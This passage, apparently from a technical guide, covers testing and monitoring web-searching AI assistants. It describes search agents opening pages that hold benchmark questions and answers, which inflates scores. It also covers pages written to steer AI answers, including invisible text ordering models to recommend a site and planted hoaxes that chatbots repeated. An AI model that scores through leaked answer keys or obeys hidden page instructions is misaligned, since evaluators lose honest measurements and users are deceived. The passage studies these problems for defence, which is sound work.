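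Without search, all 11 models scored below 2% on the new questions. With search, they scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51% to 77% on BrowseComp. GPT-5.4 did best. People found the two tests about equally hard, solving 31% of the new questions and 30% of BrowseComp's, so harder questions are unlikely to explain the drop. Some rankings also reversed. For example, GLM 5.1 scored higher than DeepSeek v3.2 on BrowseComp (68.0% to 51.4%) but lower on the new questions (33.9% to 37.6%).

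*LiveBrowseComp* measures how well agents find new information, but not whether they give up an outdated answer. Its writers removed any question whose answer might change within the 90 days, and one published example has the answer "2020" and uses the recent fact only as a clue. A test of drift also needs questions like those in *ViAdminShift*, which measures whether models replace old information.

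Newer models do better on live tasks, but still far from perfectly. *LongSearchEval* (Liu, Li and Tan, 2026) tested 16 models on 100 live-web tasks, such as finding several conference venues that meet a list of requirements. GPT-6.1-Sol scored highest with 68.8 out of 100, followed by GPT-6-Luna-Pro with 65.9. GPT-5.4 scored 54.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 38.5. The 95% range for the difference between the top two scores is −5.7 to 12.0, so their order could easily be due to chance. Each model attempted each task only once, and the ranges don't include variation between repeated runs.

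Liu and colleagues used an AI judge that opens the pages an answer cites and checks whether they support it. The judge agreed with a human reviewer on 94.5% of 946 answers. This method needs no written answer key, so nobody has to update one as the web changes. But the judge does not search the web itself, so the method is better suited to catching unsupported answers than outdated ones. If the assistant says that dogs can travel and cites an old page that supports this, the judge may well accept the answer unless the task requires a recent source.

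### Live web or frozen collection

A test on the live web uses whatever the search service returns that day. *CAFE* (2026) notes that this makes BrowseComp realistic but makes controlled comparisons hard to repeat. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) takes a subset of BrowseComp's questions and replaces the web with a fixed collection of documents. The collection includes human-verified documents that support the correct answer and "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't support it.

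With a frozen collection, a tester can change one part of the system at a time. *BrowseComp-Plus* paired different search methods with different agents and found that better search raised accuracy and reduced the number of searches an agent needed. Two scores on the same collection are comparable only if the search method is also the same. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), for instance, gave some agents a conventional search index of the *BrowseComp-Plus* documents and let others explore the same files with command-line tools.

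A frozen collection also allows experiments that nobody could run on the live web. *LiveBrowseComp* removed every document that supported the correct answers from the *BrowseComp-Plus* collection and let six models search what was left. On average, the models answered 26.1% of questions correctly without searching, but only 6.2% when they searched the stripped collection. Misleading documents had apparently drawn them away from answers they would otherwise have given. An assistant that finds only poor pages can therefore do worse than one that doesn't search, which could happen when the ferry operator's security filter blocks the crawler.

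A frozen collection leaves out most causes of drift. It usually leaves out the provider's own search service too, so the results describe a model using someone else's search engine. The test's correct answers date from the day the collection was frozen, so an agent that used later information would lose points. A live test includes the real service and the changing web, but the score alone can't show whether a change came from the service or the web.

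A useful compromise when testing for drift is to save the relevant pages more than once. A tester who saves the ferry pages on 31 May and again on 5 June can run any model on both sets, as often as necessary, and see whether its answer changes from yes to no. The tester still needs a live run to check whether the real service finds the new page.

### When an agent finds the answer key

Researchers usually publish their test questions and answers, and an assistant that can search the web may find them. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025) named this problem and examined it in three widely used tests, Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and GPQA. For about 3% of the questions, agents found the test, with its answers, on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell.

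Leaks can come from many other places. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied six medical tests, whose questions often come from real exams and circulate on revision sites and forums. They mainly used Tongyi Deep Research, an agent that exposes its full search record, and distinguished three kinds of leak. In the mildest, the search results include the address of a page likely to hold test material. In the next, the agent opens a page with the wording or source of the question but no answer. In the worst, it opens a page with both the question and the answer.

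In the worst kind of leak, the agent opened a page containing both the question and its answer. This happened on 507 of 2,089 questions (24%) in MedMCQA, which dates from 2022, and on 23 of 2,450 (about 1%) in the newer MedXpertQA. Finding the answer had a large effect on MedMCQA, where the agent's working answer was right 19% of the time when it opened such a page and 79% of the time one step later. Part of that increase arises because Wang and colleagues counted steps with no working answer as wrong. The two milder kinds of leak didn't consistently help.

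Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%, a figure they give for 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 24.8% on all 149 questions and 20.8% on the 77 for which no suspicious address appeared, a gap that matches their figure. But they detected a leaked answer for only three of the 149 questions. If the agent had got all three wrong, it would have scored 22.8%, so the detected leaks can explain at most about two points of the gap. The rest may be because the 77 questions were harder.

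Frequent leaks don't always inflate scores, either. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical exam test. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks could have raised its score only slightly. Valyu, another agent, had no leaks on the same questions, apparently because it searches curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical research. But it had leaks on 78% of questions from PubMedQA, a test built from PubMed articles. Testers therefore have to check for leaks in the specific combination of test and search service they use.

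New questions have an advantage here because nobody has had time to copy them, but it doesn't last. The *LiveBrowseComp* questions are now on Hugging Face, where an agent could find them. The safest course is to keep the answer key private until the last round of testing is over. For public tests, a tester can block known sites and then check what got through. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) combined a long blocklist with an AI judge that checked all 60 runs for leaked answers. *Agent2World* (2025) searched everything its agent had retrieved for any ten-word sequence that also appeared in the answer key, and found none in 50 tasks.

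The word-matching check works for long answers such as computer code, but not for the ferry question, because its answer is "no" and that word appears on many unrelated pages. The tester should instead search for the wording of the question, which could reveal a leaked copy of the tester's own spreadsheet. Finding the answer on the operator's website isn't a leak, because that is what the assistant is supposed to do.

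### What to record

He and colleagues keep two sets of records. One holds the fixed questions and answers. The other describes the search on the day it was run: the search provider, the time, the queries, the ranked results and the rules for reusing saved pages. They got Google results through an outside service that doesn't disclose which version of the ranking it uses, so the timestamped results are the only evidence of the ranking at that time. Their agent saw only summaries, which a second model wrote from the first 30,000 characters of each page. Anyone checking an answer would therefore need those summaries and the name of the model that wrote them.

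The test itself can also change. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends dating tasks and answers, and numbering the versions of the tasks, test environment and graders. The date that developers often give the model in its hidden instructions is also part of the test, though a less obvious one. *Dating the Model* (2026) found that changing this date affected scores even on question sets whose answers don't depend on time. It could matter more for questions about the present, since a model told that it is May has good reason to trust a May timetable.

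Liu and colleagues stored every message, search, page request and result in order, including the failures, which affect scoring. They label an answer "unverifiable" rather than "incorrect" when every page it cites can't be reached for reasons such as a timeout or a block on automated visitors. A missing or invented citation still counts as incorrect. Between 3.6% and 11.0% of answers were unverifiable, depending on the model. Liu and colleagues also report each model's score with all of those answers counted as correct, which raises GPT-6.1-Sol from 68.8 to 75.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 38.5 to 50.2. A dated test needs this label as well as the other four, because an answer that the tester can't check is different from one that the assistant withheld.

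They describe three ways to check such a test later. The first is to recalculate the scores from the saved records, which should give the same result every time. The second is to run the AI judge again on the saved answers, but the result may differ if the judge's provider has updated the model. The third is to visit the cited pages again, though some may have changed or disappeared.

The second and third checks are much easier to interpret if the tester has kept full copies of the pages. Liu and colleagues' research package includes the addresses and the passages the models read, but not their large store of saved pages. A tester can use the package to check whether a passage supports an answer, but not to find out what the model missed further down the page. Suppose the assistant tells someone in June that dogs can travel, and the saved passage reads "Dogs travel on the open deck only".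 The answer looks fine, but a full copy of the page might show a notice at the bottom saying that the rule ends on 31 May.

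## Monitoring a live assistant and finding the cause of a change

A monitor puts the same probe questions to a live assistant on a schedule and raises an alarm when the answers change more than they usually do. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes one called AI Watchman. Every two weeks it asks models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat text from 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues, and a public website charts how often each model refuses. It recorded two changes that OpenAI had not announced. GPT-4.1 began refusing text about Israel much more often in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion in early September.

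AI Watchman tests models without web search, so new web pages can't explain those refusals. A monitor for a search-backed assistant must record more, and each alarm has more possible causes.

### Choosing the probe questions

A monitor needs questions from the dated answer key whose answers may change and others whose answers should stay the same. It should also include some data voids, and several questions on each subject, because a monitor with only two questions about ferries would mostly measure the peculiarities of those two. In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) put 32 questions from Switzerland about phone contracts, running shoes, laptops and house sales to four AI search services. Repeated answers to some questions shared more than 80% of their sources, while repeated answers to others shared less than 20%.

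The wording of each probe question then has to stay the same, down to the punctuation. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the consistency of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. They made trivial edits to 200 queries, such as changing "what is" to "what's" or adding a question mark. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to the top of the list, the sources before and after an edit had a similarity of 0.49, compared with 0.69 for two runs of an unchanged query. Google's ordinary results were steadier, at 0.74 with an edit and 0.86 without one. A tester who wants to cover different phrasings should add each one as a separate question and keep the original.

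Dai and colleagues fixed the revision of every Wikipedia page so that later edits couldn't alter their test, but they changed the procedure partway through. From 15 August 2025, when a model refused a text because of its length, the system shortened the text and resubmitted it. That could lower the refusal rate even if the model hadn't changed. A tester who has to make such a change should note the date and run the old and new procedures side by side for a round or two.

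### Fixing language, location and interface

Grossman and colleagues also ran each of 100 queries twice at the same time and measured the overlap between the two lists of pages, as the share of all pages listed that were on both lists. When the city and type of device were the same, the overlap between two AI Overviews was 66%. Moving one run from New Jersey to Texas reduced the overlap only to 64%, but switching from a phone to a desktop computer reduced it to 55%. Location may matter more for questions about local services, so a tester should keep the location and type of device constant, along with the language of the question and the account settings.

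Testers often prefer a provider's developer interface, or API, because it is easier to automate and returns better records, but it is not the same product as the chat window. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports that the API and the chat window cited largely different sources for the same prompts, though they often chose the same answer. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, concludes that a test of an API describes only that API, not what consumers see.

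In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between ChatGPT's website and OpenAI's API by asking 80 questions 20 times on each. They added five pages of Google results for each question. The API and Google together returned only 26% to 28% of the pages that the website's answers cited, and about half of the sites. Grossman and colleagues found a closer match with a commercial service that collects Google's public results page. Its AI Overview sources matched those in a signed-in browser as closely as two of the service's own runs matched each other. The service copies the page that users see, whereas an API is a separate route to the model.

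A service can switch models without notice even when its interface stays the same. Two of Jiang and colleagues' sessions changed to a fallback model after 14 and 16 successful runs. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of mental health answers, found that none of the three developers it examined disclosed which model version served free users who weren't logged in. A monitor should save the model's name with every answer if the service provides it, and space out its questions so that heavy use doesn't trigger a fallback.

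### Repeating each question

Mehri, Mehrbod and two colleagues (2026) prove in *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* that asking once per occasion cannot separate chance from daily change, however many days the monitor runs. They founded a company that sells such measurements, but their argument is easy to check. Suppose one assistant always has access to a certain page and cites it in 60% of answers. Another cites the page in 75% of answers when it has access, but loses access on a random 20% of days. A tester who asks once a day will see the same pattern from both, because 80% of 75% is 60%. Asking twice on the same day reveals the difference. When the first answer cites the page, the second will also cite it 60% of the time with the first assistant and 75% of the time with the other. Repeating the question on the same day provides the same within-snapshot baseline that the audit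 of frozen collections used.

Measurements of source turnover show how much the baseline matters. Schulte and colleagues followed their questions for about eight weeks and separately repeated them within a day. Mehri and colleagues asked ChatGPT 100 questions three times on each of 12 occasions over six days. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (*Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, 2025) sent several thousand queries to Google and five AI search systems, once in July or August 2025 and again in September. The table gives the average share of sources that repeated runs had in common.

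| Service | Study | Time between answers | Sources in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (sites) | Mehri and colleagues | Same occasion | 30% |
| ChatGPT (sites) | Mehri and colleagues | Different days | 28% |
| Four AI services | Schulte and colleagues | Within 24 hours | 32–43% |
| Four AI services | Schulte and colleagues | Consecutive days | 34–42% |
| AI Overviews (pages) | Grossman and colleagues | None | 66% |
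| AI Overviews (pages) | Kirsten and colleagues | About two months | 18% |
| Google's ordinary results (pages) | Grossman and colleagues | None | 78% |
| Google's ordinary results (pages) | Kirsten and colleagues | About two months | 45% |

Most of ChatGPT's citations change from one day to the next, but asking the same question twice in one day changes nearly as many. Almost all of the turnover over a few days is therefore ordinary variation. Over two months, AI Overviews lose far more sources than differ between simultaneous runs. The two studies used different queries, so the difference between their figures is only a rough estimate, but it is probably too large for chance alone to explain.

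### Ninety days of citations

Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, collected answers for long enough to measure the slower change. From 24 June to 21 September 2026, their monitoring platform sent ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 651 questions about American home internet service every day. This produced 143,249 answers with 396,188 citations. Another 55 questions about specialised business software brought the total to 158,099 answers.

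They divided the 90 days into 14-day periods and counted each page's citations in each period. Some pages of a website attract many citations and others few. Chen and Koudas calculated how much of this variation between pages of the same website two periods had in common:

| Time between periods | ChatGPT | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 40% | 47% | 22% |
| Ten weeks | 14% | 29% | 0% |

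These percentages measure how closely one period's pattern of citations matches another's, so 14% doesn't mean that 14% of the pages were still cited. Even within a single period, only 63% to 67% of the variation was repeatable, so that is about the highest match to expect between periods. Relative to that maximum, ChatGPT's citations had lost more than a third of their pattern after two weeks and most of it after ten.

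Splitting the same data into odd and even days hides this drift. When Chen and Koudas compared citations this way, the counts looked very stable, with a correlation of 0.82. A page that ChatGPT cites every day in July and never in September will have similar totals on odd and even days. To find drift, a tester has to compare early answers with late ones.

The exact rates may not apply to other assistants. Chen and Koudas tested small, cheap models through APIs (GPT-5.4 nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Perplexity's Sonar) on commercial questions only. Perplexity cited nothing in 96% of its answers, so its 22% and 0% are based on few citations. In tests by Kirsten and colleagues a year earlier, Sonar consulted about 14 web pages per query, so it may cite so rarely only in Chen and Koudas's set-up.

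### Setting the schedule

For a subject with no expected news, a round of questions every week or two is a reasonable compromise, with each question repeated at least twice per round. Daily rounds reveal little about drift, because most of the difference between one day and the next is chance. After a two-month gap, a tester could see that the sources had changed but not when, and the old pages might be gone. Daily rounds make sense when the facts change daily or when someone has a reason to publish misleading pages by a certain date.

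Each round should cover more than one day. Mehri and colleagues tested AI Overviews on six days within an eight-day span, and the first day differed from all the others. All of their longest comparisons included that day, so the difference looked like decay over time. Accounting for it cut the estimated daily loss of cited pages by 66%. Adding questions would not have helped, because an unusual day affects all of them. In their simulation of this kind of error, margins of error that ignored differences between days contained the true value 76% of the time with 25 questions and 16% with 1,600.

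### Why sources change faster than answers

Kirsten and colleagues found that AI Overviews covered much the same topics two months later, although only 18% of the links were the same. Many pages on a well-known subject contain the same facts, so replacing one with another doesn't necessarily change the answer. The replacement often comes from the same site. Jiang and colleagues found that the pages retrieved in repeated runs on ChatGPT's website overlapped by about 30%, and the sites by about 40%.

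The model's trained knowledge also helps keep the answer stable. When ChatGPT named an internet brand that the question hadn't mentioned, Chen and Koudas found no cited page naming the brand in 46% of cases. In those cases, the sources could change completely and the answer could still name the brand. Schulte and colleagues also found that brand mentions, with 45% to 59% in common from one day to the next, changed less than sources.

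An assistant's answer can still change when the topics it covers stay the same. Kirsten and colleagues used an AI tool to list the broad concepts in each response, and a "yes" and a "no" to the same question can cover the same concepts. In a separate test, they asked questions that call for a yes, a no or a mixed answer, and repeated them five minutes later. Between 9% and 27% of the verdicts changed, depending on the system, even at the least random setting available. An AI Overview first denied that the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre and then confirmed it. In the two-month comparison, they asked each question only once per round, so they could not tell how much of the source turnover was this kind of variation.

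Sources and wording also tend to change together. After the trivial edits by Grossman and colleagues, AI Overviews with more similar sources had more similar text (correlation 0.62). The connection is probably strongest on obscure subjects. For large internet providers, a cited independent page that named a brand raised the odds of ChatGPT naming it about 4-fold. For the little-known software vendors in Chen and Koudas's second set, the odds rose about 40-fold. The Brennick ferry is much more like the little-known vendors, so if the operator's page disappears from the results, the answer may well change too.

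### How many answers to collect

Suppose a tester wants to know whether an assistant has started to cite the pet-transport firm's website more often. Two rounds of answers are enough to compare, and the Washington Post used two rounds for its election questions. The number of answers needed in each round depends on the size of the rise. Let $p_1$ be the share of answers that cite the site in the first round, $p_2$ the share in the second, and $\bar p$ their average. Then

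$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of the stated size.

| Share in first round | Share in second round | Independent answers per round |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 22% | about 54 |
| 4% | 10% | about 283 |
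| 4% | 6% | about 1,860 |

The difference in the last row is a ninth of that in the first, so the squared difference in the formula is 81 times smaller. The required number of answers rises only about 34-fold because shares near 4% vary less than shares near 22%. With 54 answers, the tester would expect only about two citations in the first round. The formula is rough for such small counts, and the usual correction raises the required number to about 65.

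The table assumes independent answers, and repeats of one question are not independent. An assistant might cite the pet-transport firm nearly every time someone asks about dogs and never when someone asks about bicycles. Asking about dogs 54 times would give a good estimate for that question and almost no information about the others. If the tester repeats each question $m$ times, and answers to the same question have a correlation of $\rho$, the number of answers has to be divided by

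$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With six questions asked nine times each and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5, so the 54 answers provide about as much information as 11 independent ones. Asking 54 different questions once each would provide as much information as 54 independent answers.

Using the same questions in both rounds helps because stable differences between the questions cancel out. The tester then needs to know how much the change varies from question to question. If the site gained citations only in answers about dogs, more repeats would make the tester more certain of that gain but would not show whether it extends to ferry questions in general.

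Successive days overlap in the same way. Mehri and colleagues give a standard formula for a series of $n$ results in which each has a correlation of $\rho$ with the one before it. The series carries about as much information as $n(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$ independent results. With a correlation of 0.5, thirty daily answers to the dog question carry about as much information as ten independent answers.

Following one site on one question requires fewer answers, but still more than most people collect. If three answers in a row don't cite the site, its true rate could still be as high as 63%. Schulte and colleagues recommend asking each question seven times a day to estimate how often a service names a brand, or eight times a day for sources, and averaging the results over two to four weeks. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (Sielinski, 2026) sampled three services daily for nine days and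 also every ten minutes, and found that many apparent differences between sites' citation rates were within the margin of error.

### Recording each run

The monitor should record the queries, retrieved pages, citations and answers for every run, as in a dated test. It also has to distinguish between failed requests, answers given without searching, and searches that lead to no citations. ChatGPT gave no citations in 58% of the repeated runs by Schulte and colleagues, mainly because it often doesn't search when asked for a definition. If a tester records a failed request as an answer without the ferry operator's page, the page will seem to disappear one week and return the next.

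A monitor also needs a fixed rule for combining rounds. Mehri and colleagues studied pairs of queries and sites in AI Overviews and found that the site appeared for 19% of pairs in an average round. Counting a site as present if it appeared in any of 11 to 13 rounds raised the figure to 72%. A monitor that used this rule would show a site's presence rising month after month simply because the monitor had been running longer.

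### Setting alarm thresholds

A test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time is fine for a single comparison. If it is run every week for a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 93%. A monitor that runs the test on each of 20 websites every week would average one false alarm a week. The threshold for raising an alarm therefore has to account for how often the monitor checks and how many things it tracks.

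The alarm rule in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* is a useful model. Its monitor checked 189 model services every hour for more than four months, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would have produced about nine false alarms an hour. Instead, the monitor compared each day's readings with the previous day's and raised an alarm only if the difference exceeded its own recent average by at least 12 standard deviations (a measure of normal fluctuation) and was also above a fixed minimum. The first condition allows for services that are always erratic, and the second excludes changes too small to matter. The monitor reported 37 suspected changes on 29 services.

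An alarm threshold of twelve standard deviations would be far too high for weekly citation counts. Suppose a monitor collects 500 independent answers a week, and an average of 20 cite the pet-transport firm. The standard deviation is about 4.4, so even an alarm set at three standard deviations above the average would go off only at 34 citations. If the true average rose to 25, the count would reach 34 only about once in five months.

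A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is better at finding a small rise that lasts. Suppose the old average is 20 citations a week and the tester wants to detect a rise to 25. Each week the tester subtracts 22.5, the midpoint, from the number of citations and adds the result to a running total, resetting the total to zero if it falls below. While the average stays at 20, the total keeps falling back toward zero, but at an average of 25 it grows by about 2.5 a week. An alarm at a total of 20 would typically catch the rise in about two months, and false alarms would be rare. The tester should set these numbers from several weeks of the monitor's own results, because real answers are not fully independent.

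*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses another approach, e-values, which suits monitors that people check constantly. An e-value works like the balance of a gambler who keeps betting that something has changed. The balance starts at 1 and isn't expected to grow if nothing has changed. If the monitor raises an alarm when the balance reaches 20, the chance of it ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, no matter how often someone checks.

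Source alarms and answer alarms should lead to different responses. New citations alone are seldom urgent, because some turnover is normal, though they can show the tester where to look. If the answer to a question about a stable fact switches from yes to no, the tester should look into it the same day. The tester should first ask the question again in a fresh batch, since a chance result will usually disappear, and then check whether the fact itself has changed.

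### Finding the cause by replay

If the operator still allows dogs but the assistant now says otherwise, the tester can replay the question with some parts held fixed. Suppose the provider updated the model between May and June, and the tester has saved the pages retrieved in each month. Running each model 20 times on each set of pages might give these numbers of "yes" answers:

| | Pages from May | Pages from June |
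|---|---|---|
| Old model | 18 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| New model | 17 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The tester starts by giving the new model the May pages. The count barely moves, from 18 to 17, so the new model handles those pages much as the old one did. The tester then gives the new model the June pages. The count drops to 3, so the change in pages caused the drop.

The remaining combination, the old model with the June pages, is also worth running. If the old model had answered yes 16 times with those pages, the error would have required both the new model and the new pages. If the tester suspects the pages, they can change the set one page at a time, for example by adding the old forum thread to the May set.

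The replay must keep the pages in their original order, because order can affect which sources a model cites. Chen and Koudas gave GPT-5.4 nano the same eight sources in rotation. It cited a source in 60% of answers when that source came first and in 43% when it came last, while the Gemini model showed no such effect. The date in the model's instructions should also match the original run. If the replay is set up correctly, the old model with the old pages should reproduce the original answers about as well as a second run would have. Providers retire models, and Jiang and colleagues lost access to two before they had finished collecting answers. It is safest to run the old model on a stored set of pages while the model is still available.

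Replaying saved pages doesn't show why the pages changed. A new model can be the cause, because the model writes the search queries. Jiang and colleagues recorded an average of 2.4 queries per answer from GPT-5.2, 1.1 from GPT-5.3 and 1.5 from GPT-5.5, all in the faster "Instant" mode. For questions in Chinese, GPT-5.2 searched in both Chinese and English 97% of the time, whereas the two later models searched only in English in about two-thirds of runs. A Chinese page could therefore disappear from the results even though nobody had edited it or changed how it is ranked. A tester who controls the search service can check this by sending the old queries again. If they still retrieve the missing page, the new queries caused it to disappear.

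### Retrieval and page properties

Chen and Koudas used a different kind of replay to see how much of the variation in citations arises during the search. After the 90 days, they sent the 651 questions through the APIs again, 13 times on 11 days. ChatGPT's API returned its search queries and a ranked list of the sources it found. On average, ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question and cited 3. All 22,315 citations were to pages on the list. ChatGPT cited 44% of the pages ranked first and 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th.

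For each page, they recorded how often the replayed searches returned it and how often it ranked in the top five. These two measures explained 32% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages of the same website (95% range 24% to 42%). The 14 page properties they measured, such as length, headings and age, together explained 2.8%. In the software market the figures were 30% and 10%, but there were too few pages to be sure the two figures really differed.

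Some of this result was inevitable, since ChatGPT can't cite a page that it hasn't retrieved. The result shows that most of the explainable variation arises at the search step, but not why the search favours certain pages. The replay explained 42% of the variation in answers from the last days of the collection but only 14% in those from the first two weeks, so a tester should replay a question within days of an alarm.

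The same study shows how easily someone could blame the wrong page property. Marketing advisers recommend several features for attracting AI citations, and pages with those features did receive more citations. The advantage disappeared when Chen and Koudas compared pages of the same website:

| Feature | Change in citations, comparing across websites | Change in citations, comparing within a website |
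|---|---|---|
| Block of frequently asked questions | +18.1% | −3.4% |
| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| Named author | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| Structured data for search engines | +7.5% | −5.3% |
| Faster loading | +11.7% | −1.1% |

None of the figures in the last column is statistically distinguishable from zero. Websites that attract many citations for other reasons also tend to use these features. Question blocks, for example, appeared on 43% of pages in the most-cited quarter of websites and 23% in the least-cited quarter. Pages whose titles or paragraphs closely matched the questions did keep their advantage, at about 14% to 16% more citations for a typical difference in match. Pages on one site can still differ in ways that the study didn't measure, so the closer match may not be what caused the extra citations.

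### What an outsider cannot determine

An outsider who cannot see the retrieved pages cannot tell whether the ferry operator's page disappeared from the citations because the search stopped returning it or because the model read it and cited something else. The outsider also cannot measure the exposure rate or the adoption rate. New queries, a new ranking and a deliberate exclusion of the site can all look the same.

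Even a list labelled as search results may not contain what the model read. Mehri and colleagues examined ChatGPT's consumer website through a data-collection service and found that only 5 of 604 cited addresses appeared among the 1,481 search results the site displayed. Chen and Koudas found every cited page on the API's list, so the website and the API expose different information. For Gemini and Perplexity, Mehri and colleagues found that every listed page was also cited, which suggests that the lists omit pages the models read but didn't cite. A tester should compare such a list with the citations before using the list to calculate exposure.

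Google can't replace the missing search either. In Chen and Koudas's replay, 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were absent from Google's top 50 results for the same queries.

Visiting the cited page can also mislead, because the assistant may have used an older copy. In an experiment described in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), researchers published 27 articles and questioned ten AI search services daily. They deleted the articles after day 11, but several services still cited some of them, one through day 15. A block in a site's robots.txt file also doesn't prove that the crawler was kept out. In Chen and Koudas's study, about 7% of the pages ChatGPT cited were on sites whose robots.txt files disallowed its search crawler when the researchers checked.

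A site owner can help by checking the server log, which may show whether the assistant fetched the page before answering. The log won't show whether the model used the page, and an assistant that relies on a stored copy may answer without fetching it.

Changes to the model are similarly hard to explain from outside. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* detects very small changes but can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. When the researchers asked four companies about suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

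If the assistant stops citing the operator's page in its ferry answers on 5 June, an outsider can establish the date, show that the change exceeds ordinary variation and confirm that the page's text is the same as in May. To find out why the citations stopped, the outsider would have to ask the provider.

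## Testing for web pages written to steer AI answers

The pet-transport firm that published a false article about the Brennick ferry may win a customer each time an assistant repeats it. Marketers use the term generative engine optimization (GEO) for writing or placing web content so that AI answers will cite or repeat it. GEO also includes honest work, such as making a page clearer, so a tester has to identify which pages are deceptive as well as which ones change answers.

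Aggarwal and colleagues coined the term in a 2023 paper on rewriting pages to make them more prominent in AI answers. As Guerra, Jobe and colleagues recount in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026), adding citations to a page ranked fifth increased its presence in the answers by up to 115.1%. That figure describes pages the system was already considering, whereas a page on the live web first has to be among those the system considers.

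### Getting a page retrieved and repeated

Ordinary search optimization tries to raise a page's rank in the results for queries that people type. Readers see the page next to its competitors and can judge the source themselves. To influence a search-backed assistant's answer, a page has to match queries that the assistant writes, and the model then has to use the page's content. *SafeGEO* (2026) notes that page owners may want a system to cite, summarize, absorb or recommend their content, and a page can achieve one of these without the others.

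*Position* (2026) describes two ways a seller can steer an assistant's answers. The seller can rework its own website to suit the assistant, or place many favourable posts on sites that assistants often cite. *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025) found that AI search strongly favours third-party coverage over brands' own pages, which gives sellers a reason to post on other sites.

The choice of site strongly affects these tests. In the matched tests in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, one article on a site that a service often cited had more effect than 20 similar posts on a site it rarely cited. Posts on a self-hosted blog received no citations within a week, even after the researchers had published 40. If a tester puts one page on a new website and never sees it in an answer, the search may not have found it, so the result doesn't show whether the model would have repeated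 the page's claims.

### Telling clear writing from manipulation

| Kind of page | Example about the ferry | What the tester checks |
|---|---|---|
| Clear writing | The operator moves its rule on dogs to the top of the page | Whether the rule is accurate |
| Undisclosed promotion | The pet-transport firm ranks itself first among ways to travel with a dog, on a site that looks independent | Who wrote the page and who paid for it |
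| Invented fact | The firm's article claims that the ferry refuses dogs | Whether a better source contradicts the claim |
| Hidden instruction | Invisible text on the firm's page orders AI models to recommend it | Whether the page's code contains text that readers can't see |

*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) found that text closely matching a user's words is especially persuasive to models. A model may therefore favor a site that claims to sell "the best and cheapest smartphones" whether or not the claim is true. Ordinary search optimization also treats such matching as good practice, so a page's style is a poor guide to its honesty, and a tester has to check the facts.

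*E-GEO* (2025) rewrote product listings and had an AI model rank each new version against the same competitors. With a simple defence in place, the model ranked listings higher for better descriptions but not for manipulation. The most effective rewrites kept the facts and made concrete details easier to compare. The test was a simulation without live indexing or paid placement, but it shows that a rewrite can improve a page's ranking without deceiving anyone.

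The live experiments described below used ordinary readable text, so they don't show how assistants respond to hidden instructions.

### A hot dog champion and two invented brands

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, spent about 20 minutes writing an article for his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place. The others on the list were either invented or real journalists who had given permission. He told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours. Claude did not repeat it. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* suggests that Claude was either more discerning or slower to pick up the page.

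Results were mixed afterwards. The Donut's *It's surprisingly easy to 'hack' the leading AI chatbots* (2026) reported on 24 February that the trick still worked on Google's AI Overviews. When Gizmodo asked which tech journalists could eat the most hot dogs, the AI Overview named nobody, and its answers to further questions mentioned a "misinformation case". ChatGPT eventually dismissed the claim too, with links to Germain's page and to follow-up coverage. The companies may have corrected these answers, but by then the assistants could also draw on articles exposing the hoax. Germain had planted a second page, about traffic police who excel at hula-hooping. When his Scientific American interviewer looked up the subject during their conversation, the AI Overview included the officers he had invented.

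*I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* (Makosiewicz, 2025) describes a larger test by Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing software, including a tool for tracking brands in AI answers. Makosiewicz created a website for Xarumei, an imaginary maker of luxury paperweights, and asked eight AI products 56 questions. Many of the questions had false premises, such as one that asked how the company was handling complaints about a faulty batch. The two ChatGPT models each answered 53 or 54 correctly. Perplexity failed about 40% of the questions and sometimes confused Xarumei with the phone maker Xiaomi.

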